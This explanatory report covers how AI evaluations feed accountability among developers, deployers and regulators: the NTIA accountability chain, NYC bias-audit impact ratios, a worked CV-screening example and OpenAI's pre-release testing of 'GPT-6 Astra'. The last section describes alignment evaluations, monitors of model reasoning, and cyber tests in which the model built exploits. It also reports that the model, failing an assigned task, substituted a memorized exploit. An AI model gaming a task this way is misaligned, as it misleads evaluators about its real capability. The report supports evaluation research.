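# What AI evaluations are for: developers, deployers and regulators in accountability regimes

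## How evaluations make AI companies answerable

An AI evaluation is a structured examination of an AI model, a system built on a model, or the organisation behind it. It produces a finding, such as a score, a list of faults, a written opinion or a certificate. Companies that build AI evaluate it before they release it, organisations that buy it check whether it works for them, and government agencies check whether it complies with the law. In recent years, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have begun to write evaluations into rules for AI, on the theory that a company will manage risks better if it has to show evidence about them to somebody else. Whether this works depends on who receives the evidence and what they can do with it.

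### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on the government of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens proposed this narrow definition because he found the word too vague to be useful. In political talk it can mean almost anything good, such as openness, fairness or a sense of responsibility. Much of the writing on AI has since adopted the narrow definition.

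Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires the threat of sanctions, since some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens includes the threat in his definition because the possibility of sanctions, even if they are never imposed, distinguishes answering to someone from volunteering information. But he prefers the broader word "consequences", because some effective forums cannot punish. An ombudsman can expose a failure, for example, but usually has to rely on parliament to press the minister. Many AI evaluators similarly can publish what they find but cannot compel anyone to act.

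Under this definition, transparency is not accountability either, because a company that publishes a document for the general public is not reporting to a particular person or body with the right to question it.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and is stricter about sanctions, holding that there is no accountability without them. The historical model is the Magna Carta of 1215, which let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a complaint to the King of England, and let the twenty-five use force if he gave no redress. Kun also adds a final step in which the developer updates the system, since on this view the purpose of judging past conduct is to improve later conduct.

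*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) gives the example of a bank that relies on an AI system to decide whether a loan customer is creditworthy. The bank must answer to the customer for the scoring algorithm. If the customer complains that the data are discriminatory, the accountability procedure is a request for an explanation, and the outcome may be a revised decision.

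Now suppose the developer tests the system and finds that it turns down sound applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. Even though this result is true and useful, the bank can carry on as before if the customer never hears of it, has no right to an explanation, or has no court or agency to turn to. Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Under the radar?* (2024), from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, and reports that evaluations may not always change what a company does or whether it releases a model. The interviews, from early 2024, are thin evidence about the industry as a whole, but they include people from the companies concerned.

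The accountability relation can also fail when nobody can identify a single responsible actor. Novelli and colleagues describe a problem of "many hands", in which data suppliers, programmers, sellers and users all contribute to an outcome. Nobody can attribute the outcome to one of them, so none of them may feel obliged to prevent it. *No One to Blame* (2026) discusses an extreme case, an incident with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in which nobody could identify the operator. An open-source community became the forum by default, but it had no one to question.

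Questioning also requires a forum that can understand the answers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises the concern that oversight weakens as AI systems become more capable than the people who govern them. Oversight is likely to weaken most where overseers must follow the reasoning they review, and less where they only need the power to intervene from outside.

### Developers, deployers and regulators

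Three parties recur in AI law. A developer builds a model or a system. A deployer, such as the bank, a hospital or an employer that screens job applications, uses an AI system in its own work. A regulator is a public body with the legal power to demand evidence, examine systems or impose measures.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, calls the developer of a system its "provider". The term also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so a person who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is not a deployer.

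A deployer can become a provider and take on a provider's duties. This matters most for high-risk systems, the Act's term for systems whose listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, brings special obligations. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which presents the text as it stood in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants has probably changed its intended purpose in this way.

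Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, is the harder case. Deployers often fine-tune general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. A bank that does this becomes, in the ordinary sense of the word, the developer of a new version. It also needs new evidence, because tests of the original may be a poor guide to the version it uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features.

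Under the Commission's guidelines, only some modifications make the modifier the provider of a general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Neither the guidelines nor the AI Act settles who must keep the modified model compliant when the change is too small to count. A company could therefore fine-tune a model, remain only a deployer, and leave documentation that no longer quite matches the model. The details for high-risk systems were also unsettled in mid-2026. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and the division of responsibilities, while lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028.

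Among regulators, the institutions that can examine AI are often not the ones that can act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, where no developer of the most capable models is based. It counted 144 institutions with a role in governing general-purpose AI. Nearly four in five existed before AI was added to their remit, and about half have enforcement powers. Governments created or proposed 31 of the institutions specifically for AI, and only four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. The rest can advise, study or test, which in Bovens's terms means they can inform a forum, but most are not themselves a forum that an AI company has reason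 to fear.

### What counts as an evaluation

People in the field do not agree on what "evaluation" covers. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees used the word narrowly, for tests that feed a model inputs and compare its outputs with some target. Others used it broadly, to include a system's effects on users and society once it is in use. The broadest use also includes the company's governance, such as who decides on a release and on what grounds.

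The choice between the narrow and broad senses of evaluation determines which harms it can detect. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the institutions in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced AI, have no mandate to monitor systems after deployment or to measure their effects on the people they score. If that is right, much of the new public capacity is for evaluation in the narrow sense, although someone refused a loan because of a system's score needs evaluation in the broad sense.

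Within this range, five types of evaluation come up again and again.

A benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its answers. Because every model gets the same set, anyone can compare the scores. But the questions don't change to match the different ways people use the model.

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws, for instance by trying to coax dangerous instructions out of it. The result is a list of failures. An empty list is hard to interpret, because the attackers may not have thought of the right attack.

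An impact assessment is a written account, usually made before a system is used, of whom it may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. It starts from the people affected and may not involve testing the model. Novelli and colleagues cite the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 US Congressional bill that would have required companies to assess the social effects of their automated decision systems.

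An audit measures a system, or how the company runs it, against stated criteria and ends in a formal opinion or report. Definitions differ on who may carry one out. In *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Goodman (2024) notes that companies can audit themselves but uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. An evaluation is independent if the evaluator neither built nor sells the system and does not depend on the result.

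A conformity assessment, which is narrower than an audit, shows that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The company may be allowed to do the assessment itself. As Novelli and colleagues explain the EU scheme, the provider of a high-risk system for use in courts does its own assessment, while a biometric identification system must be assessed by an outside body if no harmonised standards (common European technical standards) exist.

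Of the five, the audit has the strongest claim to be a form of accountability in its own right. Kun tests this claim by comparing the steps of accountability with seven audit stages, which run from discovering harms to communicating results and advocacy. Ojewale and colleagues had derived these stages from interviews with experts and a review of 435 AI audit tools. The stages cover the request for information, the response and the judgement fairly well, but none explicitly provides for discussion with the company or changes to the system. The closest they come to a sanction is advocacy, in which auditors tell an audience what they found so that somebody else may act. Even a complete audit therefore needs a forum beyond the auditor.

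### The NTIA's accountability chain

The NTIA, an agency within the Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, tried to say where that forum would come from. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the introduction to Goodman's report, the agency published a request for comment in April 2023 with 34 questions about audits, assessments and certifications of AI. It received more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing for them. Of those 175, industry sent 48 percent, nonprofit advocacy groups 37 percent and research organisations 15 percent. Nearly half of the individuals were alarmed that developers were training AI on copyrighted work without consent or payment, a subject the report mostly leaves to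 other agencies. Its pages on audits draw more on the organisations' comments.

The report, which the NTIA published in March 2024, pictures accountability as a chain with three links:

- Information comes first. Developers and deployers document their systems, disclose facts about them and give outsiders access, and developers also pass information on to deployers.
- Evaluators use the information to red-team or audit the system, whether to check the company's claims or to measure the system against outside criteria.
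- The findings feed consequences. A court may award damages, a regulator may impose a measure, or customers may buy from someone else.

Goodman calls everything in the first two links an accountability input. These inputs are the documents, disclosures, system access, test results and audit reports that help others hold an AI company answerable, and the consequences are the outputs. The distinction helps readers avoid the common mistake of treating inputs as accountability itself. The NTIA acknowledges that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable, and the Ada Lovelace Institute told the agency the same about assessments.

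The chain explains better than Bovens's definition where a judge or regulator might get usable evidence, which Bovens had less need to explain because he was writing about public officials. But its account of the forum is weaker, because the forum appears only at the end, as "liability, regulation, market", three mechanisms with very different powers. A regulator can summon and question a company, while customers can mostly just leave, and only if they can understand the evidence and have an alternative. The chain also has no separate step for debate between the company and the forum, and Kun notes that discussions of accountable AI often omit this step.

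The report ends with eight recommendations to the federal government. Three call for guidance on audits, disclosure and liability rules. Two call for supporting research and providing independent evaluators with people, data and computing power. The last three are requirements: independent evaluations of high-risk systems, more capacity across government to oversee AI, and sound AI practices from companies that hold federal contracts or grants.

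Commenters disagreed about mandatory audits. NTIA's chapter *AI System Evaluations* (2024) records doubts about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria. Some commenters were tired of decades of self-regulation in technology. Others feared box-ticking, or "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. The agency favoured requiring audits of designated high-risk systems wherever regulators had the authority to do so. At a minimum, these audits should be able to check a company's claims about a system's performance and limits, and its controls over the system. Goodman wanted some systems evaluated both before release and at intervals afterwards.

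Goodman conceded that the field might be too immature to audit every high-risk system at once and that the requirement might have to wait. According to the report, the requirement was also likely to make the field mature faster. Auditors have little reason to invest in methods that nobody has to buy, so a legal duty with a delayed start could create demand and give them time to develop the methods. The risk is that companies will rely on weak audits in the meantime, which is what the critics of audit-washing were worried about.

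Federal policy changed before the government could carry out the plan. Several of the recommendations built on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which directed federal agencies to develop guidance for testing and evaluation. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

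## What an evaluation can be meant to show

The NTIA's recommendations have lost White House support, but its account of why people evaluate AI systems doesn't depend on them. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), another chapter of the same report, names three purposes: an evaluation can help a company improve its internal processes, assure outsiders that a system is trustworthy, or validate a claim about the system.

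One test can serve more than one purpose. The accounting firm Ernst & Young told the agency that verification could build trust among customers and also expose weak processes inside the company. That is plausible for a company that can fix what it finds before anyone else asks to see the results. Otherwise the purposes tend to conflict, because finding faults helps an engineer who wants to improve the system but makes it harder for the sales department to reassure a customer.

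### Claims and standards

Claim validation tests whether a system performs as its maker claims, within the limits the maker has stated. The NTIA saw two advantages in it. First, it lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, because the maker has already set the standard. Second, US federal and state consumer protection law already offers remedies against false commercial claims, so a negative finding can have consequences without new AI laws. Trail of Bits, a security firm, urged the agency to have auditors test systems against verifiable claims instead of accepted benchmarks.

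The weakness of testing a system against its maker's claims is that the maker chooses them. A vendor who advertises that its software "helps recruiters find great people" has promised nothing that a test could refute, and companies that expect someone to check their claims may promise less. A system can also meet its maker's claims and still break the law.

Criteria-based evaluation measures a system against criteria that don't depend on its maker's claims. The criteria may be narrow, such as whether the system's outputs discriminate unlawfully. They may cover the company's governance and the system's design, but only for one objective, such as protecting intellectual property. In theory, they can cover every risk the company has identified.

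An evaluation of this kind needs an accepted standard, which usually consists of a measure and a pass mark. Technical experts can do a lot to settle the measure. The pass mark is harder to settle because it involves deciding how much harm is too much. The NTIA treats what counts as problematic discrimination as a normative question that the law and norms of each field, such as housing, employment or finance, must answer. It also expected that standards might arrive after evaluations were needed, and that evaluators would have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods until then.

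New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 specifies what a bias audit must measure but doesn't set a passing score. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer publishes the figures. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require the employer to act on those figures, however bad they are, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

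The city also left much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had asked the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to deal with this before it finished the rules. The think tank wrote that the law defined a ratio but no procedure for judging whether an auditor had done the job adequately.

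A single set of criteria is unlikely to fill such gaps everywhere, because a self-driving car and a program that marks exams can go wrong in very different ways. The NTIA thought a modular scheme was one possible outcome, in which evaluators would apply a common parent standard and add modules for the sector or the type of model.

### Performance and process

Commenters proposed many things to evaluate, and the NTIA sorted them into two groups. The first, "system performance and impact," covers accuracy, fairness, robustness, security, legal compliance, privacy, and effects on workers, consumers and the environment. The second, "processes," covers risk management, monitoring, incident reporting, data quality, documentation, human oversight, and the involvement of people the system affects.

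An evaluation of performance shows how one version of a system did under particular conditions. An evaluation of processes shows whether the company is likely to notice and deal with problems, including in future versions. Good results on one are weak evidence about the other, because a company can document every step and still sell a poor product, while a small firm with hardly any written procedures may happen to sell a good one.

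Process evaluations are practical because the same questions suit many systems. An evaluator can ask who can approve a release, or what happens to complaints, whether the product screens CVs or reads X-rays. But a company can satisfy many process criteria on paper, and some of the NTIA's commenters feared this kind of box-ticking.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) combines the two approaches for New York's law. It proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on a financial audit, in which the auditor works from criteria set in advance. The city requires only a comparison of selection figures. The framework adds two questions about process: how the organisation controls the risk of unequal outcomes, and how it decides which harms to tackle first. These additions seem sensible because a bad figure means something different when someone at the company is responsible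 for improving it.

Financial auditing also suggests how to divide the work between companies. A firm that hires a payroll processor relies on an audited report about the processor's controls instead of inspecting them itself, and answers for its own controls. The NTIA wanted a similar arrangement for AI, with everyone along the chain from component to finished output responsible for assuring their own part.

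### What each party needs to know

Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, divide the purposes differently. They work at Meta, and they designed a questionnaire for documenting evaluations that includes a question about what the evaluation is for. They distinguish four purposes:

- Development: engineers want fast results and detailed error analysis so that they can improve a model, and care less about the overall score.
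- Selection: people choosing between models want clear differences on tasks that resemble the intended use.
- Deployment: operators and regulators want to know how a system fails, especially when failures are rare but serious.
- Research: scientists want reproducible measurements that capture the ability in question, whether or not they are of immediate practical use.

This list only partly matches the NTIA's. Development resembles the NTIA's internal improvement, although the NTIA also had a company's governance in mind. Selection has no real counterpart in the NTIA's list, even though a deployer has to choose a product before using it. Claim validation is missing from the Meta list, perhaps because Bordes and colleagues worked largely from research benchmarks, whose makers seldom try to check a vendor's advertising. Their deployment category groups operators with regulators. Both need similar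 evidence, but an operator can decide only about its own use of a system, while a regulator may be able to restrict everyone's.

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) distinguishes evaluators from their motives, which may be to compare systems, to understand why a system behaves as it does, or to gain assurance that it will behave reliably. The paper also warns that the same terms are used for different purposes. Developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to find out whether a system is safe to release, while organisations that adopt AI use the phrase for testing whether a system can take over a particular task. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses.

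Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 research papers and sorted them into six traditions, with a few papers counted in more than one. Benchmarking, which mainly aims to compare systems, made up 57 percent. Another 14 percent tested hypotheses about how systems behave, 12 percent measured underlying abilities with methods from psychology, 10 percent probed for unsafe behaviour, and 8 percent sought guarantees like those engineers want for vehicles. Only four papers, about 3 percent, measured what happens when people use a system for realistic work. These shares are rough, because the survey aimed for variety and may overrepresent benchmarking. Even so, deployers seem to be badly served, because studies of real use come closest to answering their question. Such studies are hard to organise and too slow to keep up easily with new models.

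Benchmarks mostly report averages, while safety tests and engineering assurance look for the worst cases. A buyer can plan around an average, but a regulator worried about rare and serious harm learns little from one.

Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information is worthless, in a formal sense, if it changes nobody's actions. On that view, the best way to identify an evaluation's purpose is to ask which decision it is meant to inform.

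| Party | Purpose | Question asked | Decision served | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Improve the system and the company's processes; support its own claims | Where does the system fail, and are the company's claims about it true? | What to fix, whether to release, what to advertise | Detailed error reports, quickly; a tested figure behind each claim |
| Deployer | Choose a product; gain assurance about it | Does it work well enough here, and better than the alternatives? | Whether to buy it, how to use it, when to stop | Comparable scores; results on the deployer's own cases |
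| Regulator | Validate claims; check the system against the law | Has the company told the truth, and does the system meet the legal standard? | Whether to investigate, order changes or impose a penalty | A finding against fixed criteria, with evidence that others can check |

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and marks each applicant as suitable or unsuitable for an interview, and advertises it as "95% accurate".

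To check the claim, the developer asks experienced recruiters to judge 400 CVs and then runs the tool on the same CVs. The tool's judgements match the recruiters' on 360 of them.

- Accuracy: 360 ÷ 400 = 0.90, or 90%
- Standard error: √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 400) = 0.015
- 95% interval: 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.015, or about 87% to 93%

The interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well, provided the 400 CVs are a fair sample of those the tool will process. The advertised 95% lies outside that range, so the claim fails. A tool with 95% accuracy would make about 20 mistakes in 400 CVs, and this one made 40.

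The developer learns that it must improve the tool or change the advertisement. A regulator that obtained the result would learn that the company had evidence against its own claim. But the figure doesn't show whether most of the tool's errors were rejecting suitable people or accepting unsuitable ones, or whether 90% is a good result. If only a quarter of applicants are suitable, a program that rejects everybody is right 75% of the time. The figure is also based on counting the recruiters' judgements as correct, and whether a test measures what it seems to measure is a separate problem.

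#### The impact ratio

Next, an independent auditor examines the tool's decisions on 400 other applicants, 200 from group A and 200 from group B. The tool selected 60 from group A and 42 from group B.

- Selection rate, group A: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Selection rate, group B: 42 ÷ 200 = 21%
- Impact ratio: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) uses this definition for the city's bias audits. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

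In American employment law, the usual test for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, adopted the guidelines with other federal bodies in 1978. Under them, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, since Group B received 42 selections and needed 48 to reach it.

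The rule is only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. In the example, the gap is nine percentage points with a standard error of about 4.4, which puts it at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, so the data are consistent both with a tool that selects group B half as often as group A and with one that selects both at almost the same rate. The guidelines let an employer or agency in this position look at a longer period, or at results from similar use elsewhere.

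The ratio varies even more for small groups. In the city's own example of an audit, a screening tool selects 48 percent of 1,390 men and 47 percent of 1,181 women, a ratio of 0.979. But it selects only 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.789 when compared with white men. One more selection would have raised that ratio to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as these 17 women do, though the published summary must still give the group's numbers.

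Even a precise ratio can't show whether the tool is treating people unfairly. If 60 people in each group are suitable, and the tool selects all 60 in group A but only 42 of the 60 in group B, it makes 18 mistakes in 400 decisions, an accuracy of 95.5%. The advertisement would be true, but every mistake would fall on group B. If instead only 42 people in group B are suitable and the tool selects exactly those, it makes no mistakes. The ratio is 0.70 in both cases. One commenter on the draft rules told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that an audit made up only of ratios equates bias with differences between groups. The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, since a lottery would select both groups at about the same rate but be useless for hiring.

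For this reason the EEOC guidelines use the ratio to decide when an employer has more to prove. A selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, normally by showing that its results predict job performance, that its content represents important parts of the job, or that it measures characteristics that matter for doing the job well. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, states the underlying question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these rules might apply to hiring tools that use AI.

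Under the guidelines, the agencies also look first at the whole hiring process. If interviewers later selected enough people from group B to close the gap, the agencies would usually not take action over the CV tool alone.

#### A standard can lose its backing

The federal government has since turned against the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions within the Justice Department, concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. Under the opinion's interpretation, an employer can defend a hiring practice by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. People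 who challenge the practice must prove that it caused the unequal outcomes and name an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

Effective July 31, the federal personnel office dropped its references to the guidelines, with limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

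Employers may still have to explain a ratio of 0.70. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) stresses that Title VII itself has not changed. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims over unequal outcomes, and the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Withdrawal would remove the official method for proving this, although courts may keep using the same principles. Unlike a check on the 95% claim, a criteria-based evaluation is exposed to this kind of change. Its finding may matter less to a regulator from one year to the next, even though the auditor's arithmetic stays the same.

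#### The deployer's own sample

Finally, an employer thinking of buying the tool tries it on 100 of its own recent applicants, whom its recruiters have already assessed. The tool gets 81 right.

- Accuracy: 81 ÷ 100 = 0.81, or 81%
- Standard error: √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 100) = 0.039
- 95% interval: 0.81 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or about 73% to 89%

The tool probably does worse here than in the developer's test. Given the uncertainty in both samples, the drop could be from about 1 to 17 percentage points. The employer can expect roughly one wrong decision in five, which may be reason enough not to let the tool reject people without human review.

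The employer doesn't learn the cause. Its jobs or CV formats may be different, or its recruiters may judge suitability differently. It also can't tell whether the tool would be an improvement unless it knows how often its current screeners are wrong. The sample is too small to check for adverse impact. With 50 applicants in each group and the auditor's selection rates, the tool would select about 15 people from one group and 10 or 11 from the other, so one or two more selections would raise the ratio to 0.80.

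A regulator with all three results would know that the claim was false, that the selection rates needed an explanation, and that the tool might do worse in use than in the laboratory. It would still not know whether the tool selects people who do the job well. The company could settle the complaint about its advertising by changing "95%" to "90%", but the impact ratio would still be 0.70.

### Why the purposes conflict

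To improve a system internally, engineers have to look for its worst failures and write them down. They are less likely to do either if every result goes to customers, journalists and opposing lawyers. But outsiders have little reason to trust a test they can't see, so assurance depends on disclosure. Requiring companies to publish every result would help with assurance at first, but they would probably respond by running gentler tests or fewer of them.

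Employment lawyers already plan around this problem. The National Law Review article warns that a candid self-assessment can become discoverable, meaning the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see it. It suggests that employers run such analyses through their lawyers so that legal privilege protects the results. An employer that follows this advice can acknowledge a ratio of 0.70 internally, but the applicants in group B won't learn of it, and in most cases neither will a regulator.

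New York chose to require publication, but few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the first six months after the law took effect. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and one with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The count can't prove that any employer did this, since nobody knows how many were using covered tools. But not publishing seems to have carried little risk. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective".

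A test that helps to build a system is also a poor test for proving that it works because, as Manheim explains, developers train the model for that test. If the CV company used its 400 cases to retrain the tool until it got 380 right, the new score of 95% would be weak evidence of how the tool would perform on the next 400 applicants, and the company would need fresh cases to support its claim. Auditors avoid the problem by keeping their tests secret from developers, but then the public and policymakers can't inspect the methods either. Trade secrets cause a similar problem, because other evaluators can't repeat a test if they can't see what was tested.

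A test's design can suit one purpose better than another, even when nobody hides anything. According to Bordes and colleagues, evaluations for development favour speed and diagnostic detail, those for selection favour standardisation, and those for deployment favour conservatism. A developer looking for faults in a CV-screening tool has good reason to fill its test with difficult CVs, such as those from people who changed careers or trained abroad. The tool would then score lower than it would on ordinary applicants, and a buyer who compared that score with a rival's score on easy cases would choose badly.

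Bordes and colleagues want evaluators to state the purpose of each evaluation, so that readers can judge whether it suits their own. That would help the buyer in this case, but it would not encourage candour. A developer could also keep its exploratory tests private and commit in advance to publishing the results of one final test on cases its engineers had never seen. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had run the final test only once.

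## How developers test before release and what they must report

The largest AI developers already publish test results with each major model, usually in a document called a system card. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two danger levels in the company's own rules. OpenAI still released the model on September 3, 2026, with stronger safeguards.

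### Choosing the risks

No developer can test for every harm, so developers first pick the worst ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and "self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering without human help.

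A direct test of either level would mean helping someone build a weapon. OpenAI instead asks what stops people from doing this now and tests whether the model would remove that obstacle. It believes a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. In several of its tests for the High level, the model must therefore work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. If OpenAI is mistaken about the obstacle, these tests measure the wrong thing.

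For cybersecurity, OpenAI worked from three possible disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the sabotage of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions. It considered both people misusing the model and attacks the model might start unprompted.

The system card also covers other matters, such as how Astra responds to users who may harm themselves, but the framework's danger levels apply only to the three chosen areas. A model could therefore unfairly reject job applicants without reaching any of those levels.

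### Testing during training

A model can do damage before release, because the company's engineers use early versions for their own work and because tests can go wrong. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed weaknesses in those controls. Soon afterwards, it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level. It then required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model stays within its instructions and limits, before staff could use them as coding agents. Even after the models passed, OpenAI restricted their use for an initial period.

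Automated monitors followed the models' reasoning and actions, and could page a human to stop the work. OpenAI wrote in a notice before the release that this monitoring also covered training and evaluation. The company paused any work that didn't meet the new rules.

Outsiders usually learn about such tests late, if at all. Many legal duties start only when a company releases a model, and by then its staff may have been using the model for months.

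### Testing the finished model

Once the model is finished, the developer needs to know what it could do for someone who gets past the safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it could answer correctly, so the developer has to correct for refusals or test a version that doesn't refuse.

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The threshold is 80%, the score experts would get if each question went to their most common answer. Astra's results work out as follows:

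- Correct answers: 38 ÷ 60 = 63.3%
- Correct answers plus refusals: (38 + 16) ÷ 60 = 90.0%

Astra is below the threshold on the first count and above it on the second. OpenAI uses the second, which assumes that Astra could have correctly answered every question it refused or avoided answering fully. This probably overstates the model's knowledge, but when testing for danger, overestimating is safer than underestimating.

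The same correction matters less in the other three tests for the High level:

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

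Three of the four results were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It added that studies of people using the model in real laboratory work might change this conclusion. The thresholds for the two protocol tests are the 80th percentile of scores among scientists with PhDs, but OpenAI tested only 19 scientists for one and 12 for the other, so a few different volunteers could have moved either threshold by several points.

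To test for the Critical level, OpenAI used four prediction tasks based on laboratory data and included results from a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacked the usual training to refuse. In one task, the model had to predict how well newly found bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells. The best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, and Astra also missed the other three thresholds. OpenAI therefore decided not to treat Astra as Critical in biology. Three of the four thresholds rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The company admits that setting the thresholds is difficult and expects to change them.

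OpenAI also warns that its results are a lower bound, since better prompts, more time or further training might improve the model's performance. A result above a threshold therefore shows that the model has crossed it, but a result below doesn't rule that out.

#### The cybersecurity result

The Critical level for cybersecurity has no cutoff score. Under the definition OpenAI published before the release, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

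Standard benchmarks were of limited use here. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspects the model had memorized some of the answers. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different published one it had memorized. The company then built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

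The tests closest to the definition used real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, though the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

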